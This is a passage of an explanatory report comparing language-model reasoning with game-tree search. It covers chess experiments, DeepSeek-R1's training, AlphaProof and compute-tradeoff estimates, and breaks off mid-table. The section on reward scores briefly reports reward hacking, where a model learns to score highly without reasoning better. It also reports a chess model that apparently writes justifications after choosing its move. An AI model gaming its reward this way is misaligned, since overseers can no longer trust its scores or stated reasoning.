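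Text length limits this method, because a chess position takes at least 64 tokens, one for each square. A tree five moves wide and three deep has 156 positions, and Schultz and colleagues left trees of that size out of the training data because they were too long.

The ratings for internal search also don't measure how well the model finishes won games. The model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly when it was winning, so Schultz and colleagues stopped each game once either side had an advantage equivalent to 12 pawns. Comparing these ratings directly with those for external search would be unfair to external search, which had to finish the games it was winning.

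In internal search, as in a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps and then uses them. But the prompt fixes the shape of the search tree, and the training data included a strong engine's evaluation of every position in the tree. A general reasoning model has to select which lines to examine and evaluate the resulting positions without this help.

### Teaching a general model to reason about chess

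In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) started from Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of it on different kinds of chess text, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its reasoning and an answer to a chess question. A program scored only the answer, and training made higher-scoring responses more likely.

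Three of the datasets show how much the form of the text matters.

- "Best move" examples gave a position and the engine's choice, with no reasoning.
- "Best line" examples gave the next four to six moves under good play and the resulting change in the engine's evaluation.
- "Verbalized search" examples described an engine's tree search in ordinary sentences, including the lines it rejected.

The table shows how the models did when they had to choose a move without being given a list of legal moves. The average rank covers only the legal moves they chose, where 1 is the best available move and 0 is the worst. Trivial moves are pawn moves at the edge of the board and back-and-forth moves with a king or rook. The larger runs also used twice as many problems in reinforcement learning.

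| Main fine-tuning data | Legal before reinforcement learning | Legal after | Average rank after | Trivial moves after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized search | 40% | 67% | 0.53 | 46% |
| Best line | 48% | 85% | 0.63 | 64% |
| Best move | 44% | 93% | 0.71 | 31% |
| Best line, larger mixed dataset | 52% | 93% | 0.75 | 25% |
| Best move, larger mixed dataset | 55% | 98% | 0.82 | 12% |
| Both larger datasets | 54% | 98% | 0.83 | 22% |

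The original model chose a legal move 8% of the time. After fine-tuning, the versions in the table were still fairly similar, and most differences appeared during reinforcement learning. The best version's average rank of 0.83 is about the sixth-best of 30 legal moves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model, chose legal moves 94% of the time with an average rank of 0.66, or about the eleventh-best of 30.

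Training on verbalized search gave the worst result in the table, although training on written search trees had worked for MAV. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the sentences contained too little information about chess. After brief training on this dataset, a smaller model could predict 71% of the tokens with near certainty, mostly because they belonged to stock phrases it had memorized. The search text also omitted the board position after each move, which MAV writes out. MAV had already learned chess from billions of positions before it trained on search trees, whereas Qwen was learning to judge moves and describe a search at the same time.

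Reinforcement learning improved the moves much more reliably than the reasoning. In the larger "best move" run, the average rank rose from 0.62 to 0.82, but the final move often had little to do with the text before it. In one example, the model discusses moving its king and activating its rooks, then moves a pawn. The responses also didn't become longer. Dionisopoulos and colleagues think the model may have selected a move first and then written a justification for it.

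If so, much of the gain came from a better policy rather than from deliberation, even though the model produced a chain of thought every time. The larger "best line" run ended with slightly weaker moves but kept its reasoning consistent with them. Another language model graded this consistency, and its scores agreed only moderately with human graders' scores.

The trained model's advantage over gpt-oss-120b was also limited in scope. In unusual positions with a checkmate available in one move, it found the mate 14.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The trained model also played full games poorly against OpenAI's o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect this was partly because most of its training positions came from after the opening.

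### General models with and without extended reasoning

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had general models each play 30 games against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could ask for the board and a list of legal moves before moving. It lost if it repeatedly gave invalid responses or took too many steps without moving.

| Average result | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
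|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drawn | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost through invalid responses or too many steps | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Better instruction-following explains only part of the difference. Excluding the games in the last row, reasoning models won about 60% of their games and the others about 2.5%. Models without extended reasoning often failed to make progress against an opponent that kept giving them chances. In a game shown on the page *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, GPT-4o Mini had a lead worth only two pawns over a random player when the game reached the 200-move limit.

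The reasoning models were also better in other ways, so comparing the same model at different levels of reasoning effort is more informative. At low effort, OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves (a blunder reduces the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points). At medium effort, it blundered on 4.2%, and the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. Across several models, going from low to high effort raised the score against the random player by up to 20%.

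o3 with low reasoning effort did best of the models tested against a chess engine set to various levels. Its rating of 758 on Chess.com's scale is slightly above the site's average. Higher effort might have raised its rating, but it also made OpenAI's models more likely to run out of time.

Newer models appear to be stronger. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists the April 2026 leaders of the AI Chess Leaderboard, which ranks "reasoning" and "continuation" separately. In continuation, models presumably continue a game record directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the reasoning ranking with 1,869, and Gemini 3 Pro led the continuation ranking with 1,810. The 59-point gap doesn't measure what reasoning adds, because the leaders are different models, but the scores do suggest that a general model can play at a similar level by predicting the next move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues cite an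 estimate of around 1,700 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a much older OpenAI model that outputs its move without reasoning.

The results also depend on how a test presents the game. For its first text-only chess ranking in 2025, the competition platform Kaggle had models play at least 40 matches per pairing without tools or any check on their moves, according to Chessdom. A model's place in such a ranking reflects both its chess and its ability to produce legal moves unaided. OpenAI's o3 won the accompanying exhibition tournament. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* later reported Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top of Kaggle's chess ranking.

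### What longer reasoning repairs

The clearest benefit of longer reasoning is fewer illegal moves. A model that writes out its candidate moves can check each one against the board before answering. In chess training, rewarding only the final answer also reduced errors in the reasoning before it. In Dionisopoulos and colleagues' best model, the share of moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal rose from 47% to 90%.

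Reasoning can also help a model keep track of the current board, but less consistently. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the option to ask for legal moves, o4-mini's score against the random player rose from 73% to 87%, while Grok 3 Mini's fell from 62% to 37%. With only 30 games per setting, o4-mini's improvement could be chance, but it evidently managed well without the list. Putting the board and the legal moves directly in the prompt raised o4-mini's score to 97%, so part of its weakness came from having to ask for this information.

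Looking ahead is harder because the model has to update the board after every imagined move, and any error carries over into the rest of the line. If 95% of its updates were correct, only about 74% of six-move lines would end with the right position. At 99.6%, MAV's accuracy on random boards, about 98% would.

Weak position evaluation is the hardest problem to fix by reasoning. gpt-oss-120b answered 99.5% of factual questions about the board correctly and found most one-move checkmates, but its moves in ordinary positions were mediocre. A model can verify a checkmate by applying the rules. In most positions, though, the game continues beyond any line the model can write out, so the model has to evaluate the position at the end of that line.

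General models get much less practice judging chess moves than the chess transformers did, since their training seldom emphasizes chess. Proposing more moves doesn't help much unless the model also gets better at choosing among them. When Kolasani and colleagues had one copy of o4-mini choose among moves suggested by other copies, it played slightly worse with five suggestions than with three.

Queen, a program from Princeton, relies on a chess network to evaluate positions instead. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), a network from Leela Chess Zero processes the position, and a small language model turns what the network detects into a move and an explanation. Queen is rated 2,697. Without the Leela network, the language model was rated 514, which is a rough estimate because it lost all 32 of its games. The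 Leela network is rated 2,987 by itself, so passing its output through a language model lowers the rating by 290 points.

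## Whether language model reasoning works like game search

Chess and Hex gave the language models in DeepMind's experiments nearly everything a tree search needs. Questions about mathematics, code or everyday decisions often don't. In games, search depended on five conditions:

1. Exact rules determine which position follows each move.
2. Each position has a limited list of possible moves.
3. Every game ends with a correct score, which a value network can learn to estimate in advance.
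4. A search chooses better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network can learn from the search.
5. Self-play keeps supplying games at a suitable level of difficulty.

Some game programs managed without one of these. MuZero, for example, replaced the exact rules with a learned model, although longer searches helped it little in Atari. Language models often lack several of them, and the best-documented reasoning models don't use tree search.

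### One long text instead of a tree

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. No separate program grows a tree, counts visits or picks a branch. If the model backtracks, it does so within the text, by trying an approach, writing that the approach failed and starting another. The failed attempt stays in the text, where the model can still use it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to do this. DeepSeek started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and skipped the usual training on worked examples. The training repeats three steps.

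1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with a chain of thought and a final result.
2. A program compares each result with the known answer or, for code, runs a set of tests. It doesn't judge the reasoning.
3. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The strength of the third step depends on how an answer's reward r compares with the rewards of the whole group:

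A = (r − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, A is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Every token in an answer gets the same A, including those in steps that didn't help. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

This is closer to how DeepMind trained AlphaGo's self-play policy, which learned only from wins and losses, than to AlphaGo Zero's training on search results. The model's accuracy still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives. Accuracy and answer length both jumped after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536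 tokens.

Of the game players discussed earlier, the Sokoban agent is probably the most like such a model. It also learned by trial and error without a search program, and plays better when its network runs for longer before acting.

Sampling many answers and choosing one is a different way to use test-time compute. In the simplest version, majority voting, the program picks the most common result. Voting over 64 answers per question raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same competition only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while DeepSeek-R1, the finished reasoning model, reached 79.8% with one answer. Voting helps only when the correct result is the most common one. If a model gives the right result 9% of the time and one particular wrong result 20% of the time, sampling more answers makes the wrong result more likely to win.

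DeepSeek attributes the gap to the samples being independent, so that no answer can build on another. In both MCTS and a chain of thought, by contrast, earlier attempts influence later ones. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning at length. Combining voting with long reasoning also helped, raising DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%.

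Before reasoning models, developers wrote complex programs that called a model such as GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Brown, who by then worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, said in an interview with Latent Space that much of this code was unnecessary with a reasoning model, which could be asked the question directly. He said the code often made the results worse.

### Rules and moves

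Text has exact rules in the narrow sense that adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, but these rules don't determine whether the text is right. The rules of Go determine whether a move is legal and which stones it captures, but no comparable rules determine whether the next sentence of an argument follows from the previous one. A search can therefore add many steps of reasoning to a false statement and score them all as progress.

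The problem is more serious when a model acts in the world. Brown points out that a robot can simulate an action, see that it would break something and choose another, but can't undo an action it has already carried out. Search therefore needs a simulator, and for most real situations the only simulator is the model's own prediction of what will happen.

The number of possible moves is also far larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^360 possible texts of just 72 tokens, as many as the possible sequences of moves in a game of Go. Most of these texts are nonsense, and a good policy would assign them low probability, as AlphaGo's policy did with most legal moves. The size of the space therefore doesn't by itself explain why tree search is difficult for language models.

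Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, gave a more specific reason on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026. The selection formula in MCTS relies on visit counts, but a language model almost never writes the same line of thought twice. If every visit leads to a new sentence, no move gets enough visits for its average to be reliable, and two sentences that express the same idea count as different moves.

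A program can get around this by sampling a few continuations and treating them as the only moves. The search can then return to each of them, but if none contains the idea that solves the problem, more simulations won't find it. Jang also suspects the formula is too greedy for reasoning and would favor obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem. He thinks tree search suits mathematics better than, say, a business negotiation, because in mathematics one can go back and see which paths look good.

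### Scores and estimates

A program can check the answers to many questions in mathematics and programming, and the resulting scores were reliable enough for DeepSeek's training to work. Language model reasoning lacks a good estimate of the score partway through a solution, which a value network provides in Go.

DeepSeek tried to supply this estimate with a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning, but gave up for three reasons. In general reasoning, a single step is hard to define. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and people can't label enough steps by hand. And the model in training learned to get high scores from the reward model without reasoning better, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not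 worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

In reward hacking, a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward, much as KataGo's search relied on its value network's mistakes about rings. Reward hacking also affects questions without a checkable answer. DeepSeek used reward models of human preferences for such questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

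Brown argues that reasoning models can improve even where answers are hard to check, contrary to the common view. He cites OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes research reports. No program can verify that a report is the best possible, but he says that the product does very well and that people can tell a good report from a mediocre one. This shows that reasoning can help with such tasks, but not that training on them can continue for as long as AlphaGo Zero's did. Human judgment of quality is a weaker guide than the result of a game, especially once the reports are better than the judges could write.

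### Training on searched answers

DeepSeek also tried to reproduce AlphaGo Zero's loop. It had the model mark the steps of its reasoning with tags, so that the steps could serve as moves. It then used MCTS, guided by a value model trained beforehand, to search for answers to a set of questions. DeepSeek trained the language model and the value model on the answers it found, and repeated the process.

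The loop did not keep improving the model. DeepSeek limited how far each node could branch to control the number of possible continuations, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model remained the bottleneck because it guides every step of the search, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that judged individual steps accurately.

This evidence is informative because DeepSeek had the skill and computing power to make another method work, but the account is short and contains no scores. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove the approach impossible. It also reports that MCTS can improve answers after training if a good value model is available, but that its attempt to use search to improve the model repeatedly failed.

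Without that loop, training gets much less information from each answer. Jang describes MCTS as a way of improving the label for every move, which avoids having to work out which moves won the game. Reasoning models usually get one reward for an answer that may contain tens of thousands of tokens, and training has to work out which of those tokens contributed to it. Jang adds that the better labels can come from something other than search. In StarCraft, where tree search is hard to run, programs learned from separately trained opponents that specialized in beating one particular strategy.

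*DeepSearch* (2025) is the strongest recent evidence that tree search can still help. It observes that ordinary reinforcement learning on checked answers stops producing worthwhile gains after a few thousand steps, and attributes this to sampling too few answers per question, which often misses the crucial line of reasoning. The method runs MCTS during training to explore more systematically. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time, with a 5.7-fold reduction in GPU hours.

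In the MuZero experiments, too, most of the benefit of search came from using it in training rather than in play. But the model is about 450 times smaller than the 671-billion-parameter model behind DeepSeek-R1, and methods that work on small models don't always keep their advantage on large ones. Jang expects researchers to return to some form of forward search, though perhaps not AlphaGo's.

### A supply of problems

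In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so the games never become too easy or too hard. A language model that answers questions has no opponent. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model on a fixed set of questions, roughly 200,000 judging by the number of training steps and passes through the data. As the model improves, it answers more of these questions correctly on every attempt, and it no longer learns from those.

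Brown warns against expecting models that set problems for each other to improve as self-play programs do in Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, which is usually what a player wants. Outside such games, this guarantee is not useful. For example, a competition between two models to set and solve mathematics problems could reward problems that are hard only because they are tedious or badly worded.

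Brown compares the development of language models with AlphaGo's in three stages. Training on internet text corresponds to AlphaGo's training on human games, and reasoning at length corresponds to its search. The third stage, self-play, took Go programs from roughly the level of the best humans to far beyond it. At the time of the 2025 interview, Brown thought language models had no equivalent of this stage.

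### AlphaProof restores the rules

AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, is the closest successor to AlphaZero in mathematical reasoning. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The position is the list of statements still to prove, together with what is already known. A move is a tactic, a short command that carries out one step of the proof. Lean runs the tactic and either rejects it as invalid or returns the new position. As in a board game, the rules are exact and the final score is reliable, because Lean rejects a wrong proof however persuasive it is.

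A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. Because it writes tactics as text, there is no complete list of moves, so the search samples some tactics and samples more along the most important paths. Some tactics split a problem into parts that all need a proof. The search then values the position by its hardest part, just as a chess program judges a move by the opponent's strongest reply.

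Mathematics has no starting position from which self-play could reach every problem, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Wrong translations did no harm, because they still gave AlphaProof precise statements to prove or disprove. AlphaProof then learned from its own verified proofs and disproofs, and unlike DeepSeek's loop, this one improved the network. The final network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations, a level that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far larger searches.

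After this training, AlphaProof can spend more computation on a hard problem in two ways. It can search for longer, or it can generate many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and train on them before trying the original again. Training on variants makes train-time and test-time compute harder to distinguish. In the terms Jones used for Hex, it falls between preparing for all positions and optimizing for one, because the network trains on problems similar to the one it is trying to solve.

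| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours on one TPU | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

(The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. The IMO problems here exclude geometry.)

The first step in the table multiplies the computation by 360 and adds 10 to 12 percentage points, or about 4 points for every tenfold increase. The next two steps together multiply it by 1,000 and add about 5 points per tenfold increase. Deliberation helps, but each gain takes a large increase in computation. Hubert and colleagues report that training on variants often solves problems that longer searches leave unsolved.

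At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved, taking two to three days on each. Together with a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof. For problems that asked for a specific answer, a Gemini model suggested hundreds of candidates, most of which AlphaProof quickly refuted.

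AlphaProof shows that AlphaZero's method can work for reasoning when its conditions hold, but it doesn't show how often they do. Even within competition mathematics, AlphaProof with its largest compute budgets solved about three quarters of the past IMO problems in number theory and algebra but only a fifth of those in combinatorics. Research mathematics also requires new concepts, and Hubert and colleagues consider moving from solving problems to building theories particularly hard. Outside mathematics and programming, few fields have an automatic checker like Lean.

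### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and discovered strategies that no person had taught it. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does anything similar for language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such training mostly makes a model better at producing solutions that the base model could already find.

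They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after training it solves A in 90% and B in none. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows results from one of their training runs, with the model tested on olympiad-level problems that were not used in that run.

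| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first column of scores shows amortization, since the trained model solves on its first attempt some problems that the base model would have needed many attempts to solve. The second column shows that the trained model solves slightly fewer problems in 256 attempts than the base model did, so another round of training has no better material to learn from. In Hex, by contrast, a network that had learned from search made the next search much stronger.

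Other evidence in the paper supports this reading. On the 2024 AIME, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this test used only two problems. The base model's correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses, since 24 of 25 of the hardest elementary problems it solved had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

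Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to where training starts. There are so many possible texts that a language model starting from random output would almost never earn a reward. It therefore needs what it learned from human text, but that knowledge also limits which answers it generates, and training can reinforce only those answers. AlphaGo Zero's search sometimes tries moves to which the policy assigns a low probability.

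These experiments were small, which may partly explain the crossover. The run in the table used 2,000 training problems, and at 128 problems per step the model saw each of them nearly 30 times. DeepSeek's model went through its questions fewer than two times but wrote roughly ten times as many answers in total. Heavy repetition on a small set could well narrow a model's range, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models that other groups had trained with other data showed the same crossover. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 during training slightly improved results when the model was given many attempts. They leave open whether a model with much more training would overtake the base model.

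*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title, which ends "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum orders problems by difficulty. The order could matter because a model that fails every attempt at a hard problem learns nothing from it. If the model first learns from easier related problems, some later attempts may succeed and give it something to reinforce. AlphaProof's training on variants relies on the same effect. On this view, the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes from the supply of problems and can change.

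Pass@256 may also be the wrong measure of ability. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, that solution is useful only if something can pick it out from the other 255 attempts. Without a verifier, a model that is right more often on its first attempt is more capable. Random typing would also solve every problem given enough attempts, so whether "the base model could already do it" is a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues accept this last point but reply that a few hundred attempts are well within what is practical.

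One method, distillation, did raise the whole curve. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had acquired its reasoning partly through reinforcement learning, but it also had a much larger base model, so we can't tell from this result where the new abilities came from.

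### Brown's case and the case against it

Brown's experience with poker led him to expect large gains from letting language models think for longer. He adds that a model must already be fairly capable before reasoning helps, a condition that the game results alone don't suggest. He thinks that training GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to reason in this way would have achieved almost nothing, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years.

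DeepSeek's early experiments support him. Models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on AIME problems, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more made substantial gains. But DeepSeek also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version with conventional training. Through distillation, even a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. If there is a threshold, it depends much more on what a model has learned about the subject than on its size.

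This condition is another difference from games. In Hex, a search without a network could provide the first training data for a strong program, because the rules determined the legal moves, the resulting positions and the winner. AlphaGo's policy and search complemented each other partly because their information came from different sources. In a chain of thought, one network has to propose the steps, keep track of their consequences and evaluate the result. A weak model does all three badly, so it has no reliable source of correction.

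Brown grants that the comparison with fast and slow thinking has another kind of limit, which is that some questions gain almost nothing from deliberation. Someone who doesn't know when a person was born, and can't look it up, may arrive at a plausible decade by reasoning but not at the date. Many practical questions also depend on information that the reasoner doesn't have. In tic-tac-toe, as in all the board games where search did so well, everything the player needs is on the board. Brown says that GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason at length, plays tic-tac-toe decently but makes occasional mistakes, and that perfect play currently takes deliberation.

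The best objection to the claim that results in games predicted the success of reasoning models is that those results predicted too little. Someone who generalized from Atari instead of poker and Go would have expected small gains. The method that succeeded also lacked the tree search, value network and self-play that made AlphaGo Zero work, and DeepSeek arrived at it after a closer copy of AlphaGo Zero had failed. Brown's account fits this objection. He had concluded from games that language models needed some way to use more computation when answering, but he expected that finding one would take a long time. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought it might not be so hard, and Brown now says Sutskever was right.

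## Gains from longer reasoning in language models compared with gains in games

Longer answers from reasoning models may replace some training, even though these models don't search a tree. In Hex, ten times as much training reduced the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. Several estimates of this tradeoff for language models are close to the Hex figure, but they are based on much weaker measurements.

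### The first estimates

In the 2023 report that replicated the Hex experiments, Villalobos and Atkinson also looked for the tradeoff between training and inference compute in language models. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a technique can reduce either one by about an order of magnitude if the other increases by somewhat more than an order of magnitude.

Villalobos and Atkinson took most of their data on using more inference from AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that writes many candidate programs for each problem. When AlphaCode could submit only ten candidates, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Beyond that, generating more candidates didn't help, because the filter that selects the ten doesn't always choose the best ones. When a program could test every candidate, six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute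 replaced three of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in the larger figure because they had to extend the trend well beyond the data, and because gains on an easier set of mathematics problems stopped even though every candidate counted.

The rule of thumb includes no figure for chain of thought. When it was proposed, a model either reasoned step by step or didn't, so there was no range of effort to measure. People now apply the rule to reasoning models that came later.

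In an essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord put one order of inference at 0.5 to 1 order of pre-training, the initial training on text. He suggested a working formula:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference.

A model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute would then perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27. Ord warns that many methods stop improving long before a factor of 10,000 and that the benefit depends on the task. His range doesn't independently confirm the Hex result, because he took it from Jones and Villalobos and Atkinson.

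Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* simplifies the rule further: one order of magnitude more training compute replaces one order of magnitude of inference compute. A company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could then offer the same quality with 10 units on each, about a fifth of the total. If one order of magnitude of training replaces α orders of inference, total compute is lowest when training gets a share of α/(α + 1). That share is 50% at a rate of 1 and 54% at the Hex rate of 1.18, so the exact rate hardly matters as long as it is near 1. The argument fails if developers have already exhausted the known ways of reducing inference compute.

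### A comparison on science questions

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates the rate from published test results of reasoning and non-reasoning models. It groups models by training compute and by the number of tokens they generated during a test, then averages the ten best scores in each group. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis during a fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team.

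On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, one group scored 70% with 111,300 tokens. A group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens for the same score. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with the 2023 rule of thumb. But 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The 1.4 may be a miswritten factor of 14.

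The corrected figure is very close to the 1.18 measured in Hex, but this may well be a coincidence. Each group covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so models from groups nominally tenfold apart could differ by a factor of 3 to 30. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.3 orders of magnitude of tokens per order of magnitude of training compute. Many of the training compute values are also estimates, because most companies don't publish them.

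The comparison is also between different models, whereas the Hex experiment gave the same network more search. Models that write long answers are often newer and trained to reason, so the number of tokens explains only part of the difference in scores.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison, because they were released together and the larger one used nine times the training compute. The larger model scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, it also gained about five times as much from a given increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests models as agents, the smaller model gained more. A single exchange rate between training compute and reasoning tokens can't describe both tests, because a constant rate requires the two models' curves to be roughly parallel, as they were for KataGo's networks in Go.

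### Why tokens are not compute

A larger model needs more computation to produce each token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses the standard approximation that a model with N parameters needs 2N operations to produce a token. Training it on D tokens takes 6ND operations.

The usual way to use training compute efficiently is to increase the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) in equal proportion. Ten times the training compute then produces a model about 3.2 times as large. If the two groups on GPQA Diamond differed in this way, each of the smaller models' 1.6 million tokens would require about 1/3.2 as much compute as each of the larger models' 111,300. The smaller models would then have used 4.5 times as much inference compute as the larger ones, a difference of 0.66 orders of magnitude instead of 1.16. If the extra training compute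 had all gone into more data for a model of the same size, the difference would remain 1.16 orders of magnitude.

Actual models fit neither case well. The larger gpt-oss model has 5.6 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but it uses only some of them for each token, so each token takes only about 1.4 times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models are also shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size the usual training recipe recommends. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* gives one reason to shrink models further relative to that size. At a fixed inference budget, a smaller model can make more attempts at each question, so the best plan is to train a small model on far more data than usual.

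### From percent correct to Elo

Game results come in Elo points and most language model results in percentages. To compare them, one can treat each problem as an opponent and each correct answer as a win. A model that solves 20% of the problems has odds of winning of 1 to 4, and a model that solves 80% has odds of 4 to 1. The second model's odds are 16 times as high, which corresponds to a difference of 400·log₁₀ 16, or about 480 Elo points.

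By this measure, reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek's model by about 510 points, raising its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Ten times as much training in Hex gives nearly the same gain. When AlphaProof searched for 360 times as long, the share of olympiad problems it solved rose from 33.2% to 43.7%, a gain of 77 points, or about 30 for each tenfold increase in search time.

The conversion assumes that all problems are equally hard. Suppose that half of a test's problems are rated 400 points below a model and half 400 points above it. The model solves 91% of the first half and 9% of the second, for a score of 50%. If it then improves by 400 points, it solves 99% and 50%, for a score of about 75%. That rise in score converts to a gain of only 186 points. Benchmarks usually mix easy and hard problems, so converted gains are probably too small, perhaps by half or more.

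Guessing distorts the result too. On a test with four options per question, guessing alone earns 25%, which the formula counts as strength.

Tests also stop measuring improvement long before Elo ratings do. A model that started at 20% accuracy and gained the equivalent of the 2,130 Elo points that search added to AlphaGo Zero would make one mistake in about 53,000 problems, an error rate too low to measure with a test of a few hundred problems.

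Equal percentage-point gains are also unequal in Elo. Going from 50% to 60% adds 70 points, while going from 80% to 90% adds 141. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, similarly argues that the last few percent of reliability may be far more useful than a few percent in the middle. It suggests counting the "number of nines", −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A rise from 90% to 99% adds one nine, as does a rise from 99% to 99.9%.

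In many tests, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives this pattern from a model of reasoning as a partly random walk through learned skills. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the line must flatten as it nears that limit, and flattening there doesn't necessarily mean that longer reasoning has stopped making the model stronger.

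### Where current curves flatten

The most systematic recent measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. When a model's context filled up, it continued from a summary of its earlier work. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts they learned whether each answer was correct.

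The table shows the average gain between the largest budget commonly used for each benchmark and the largest budget tested. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
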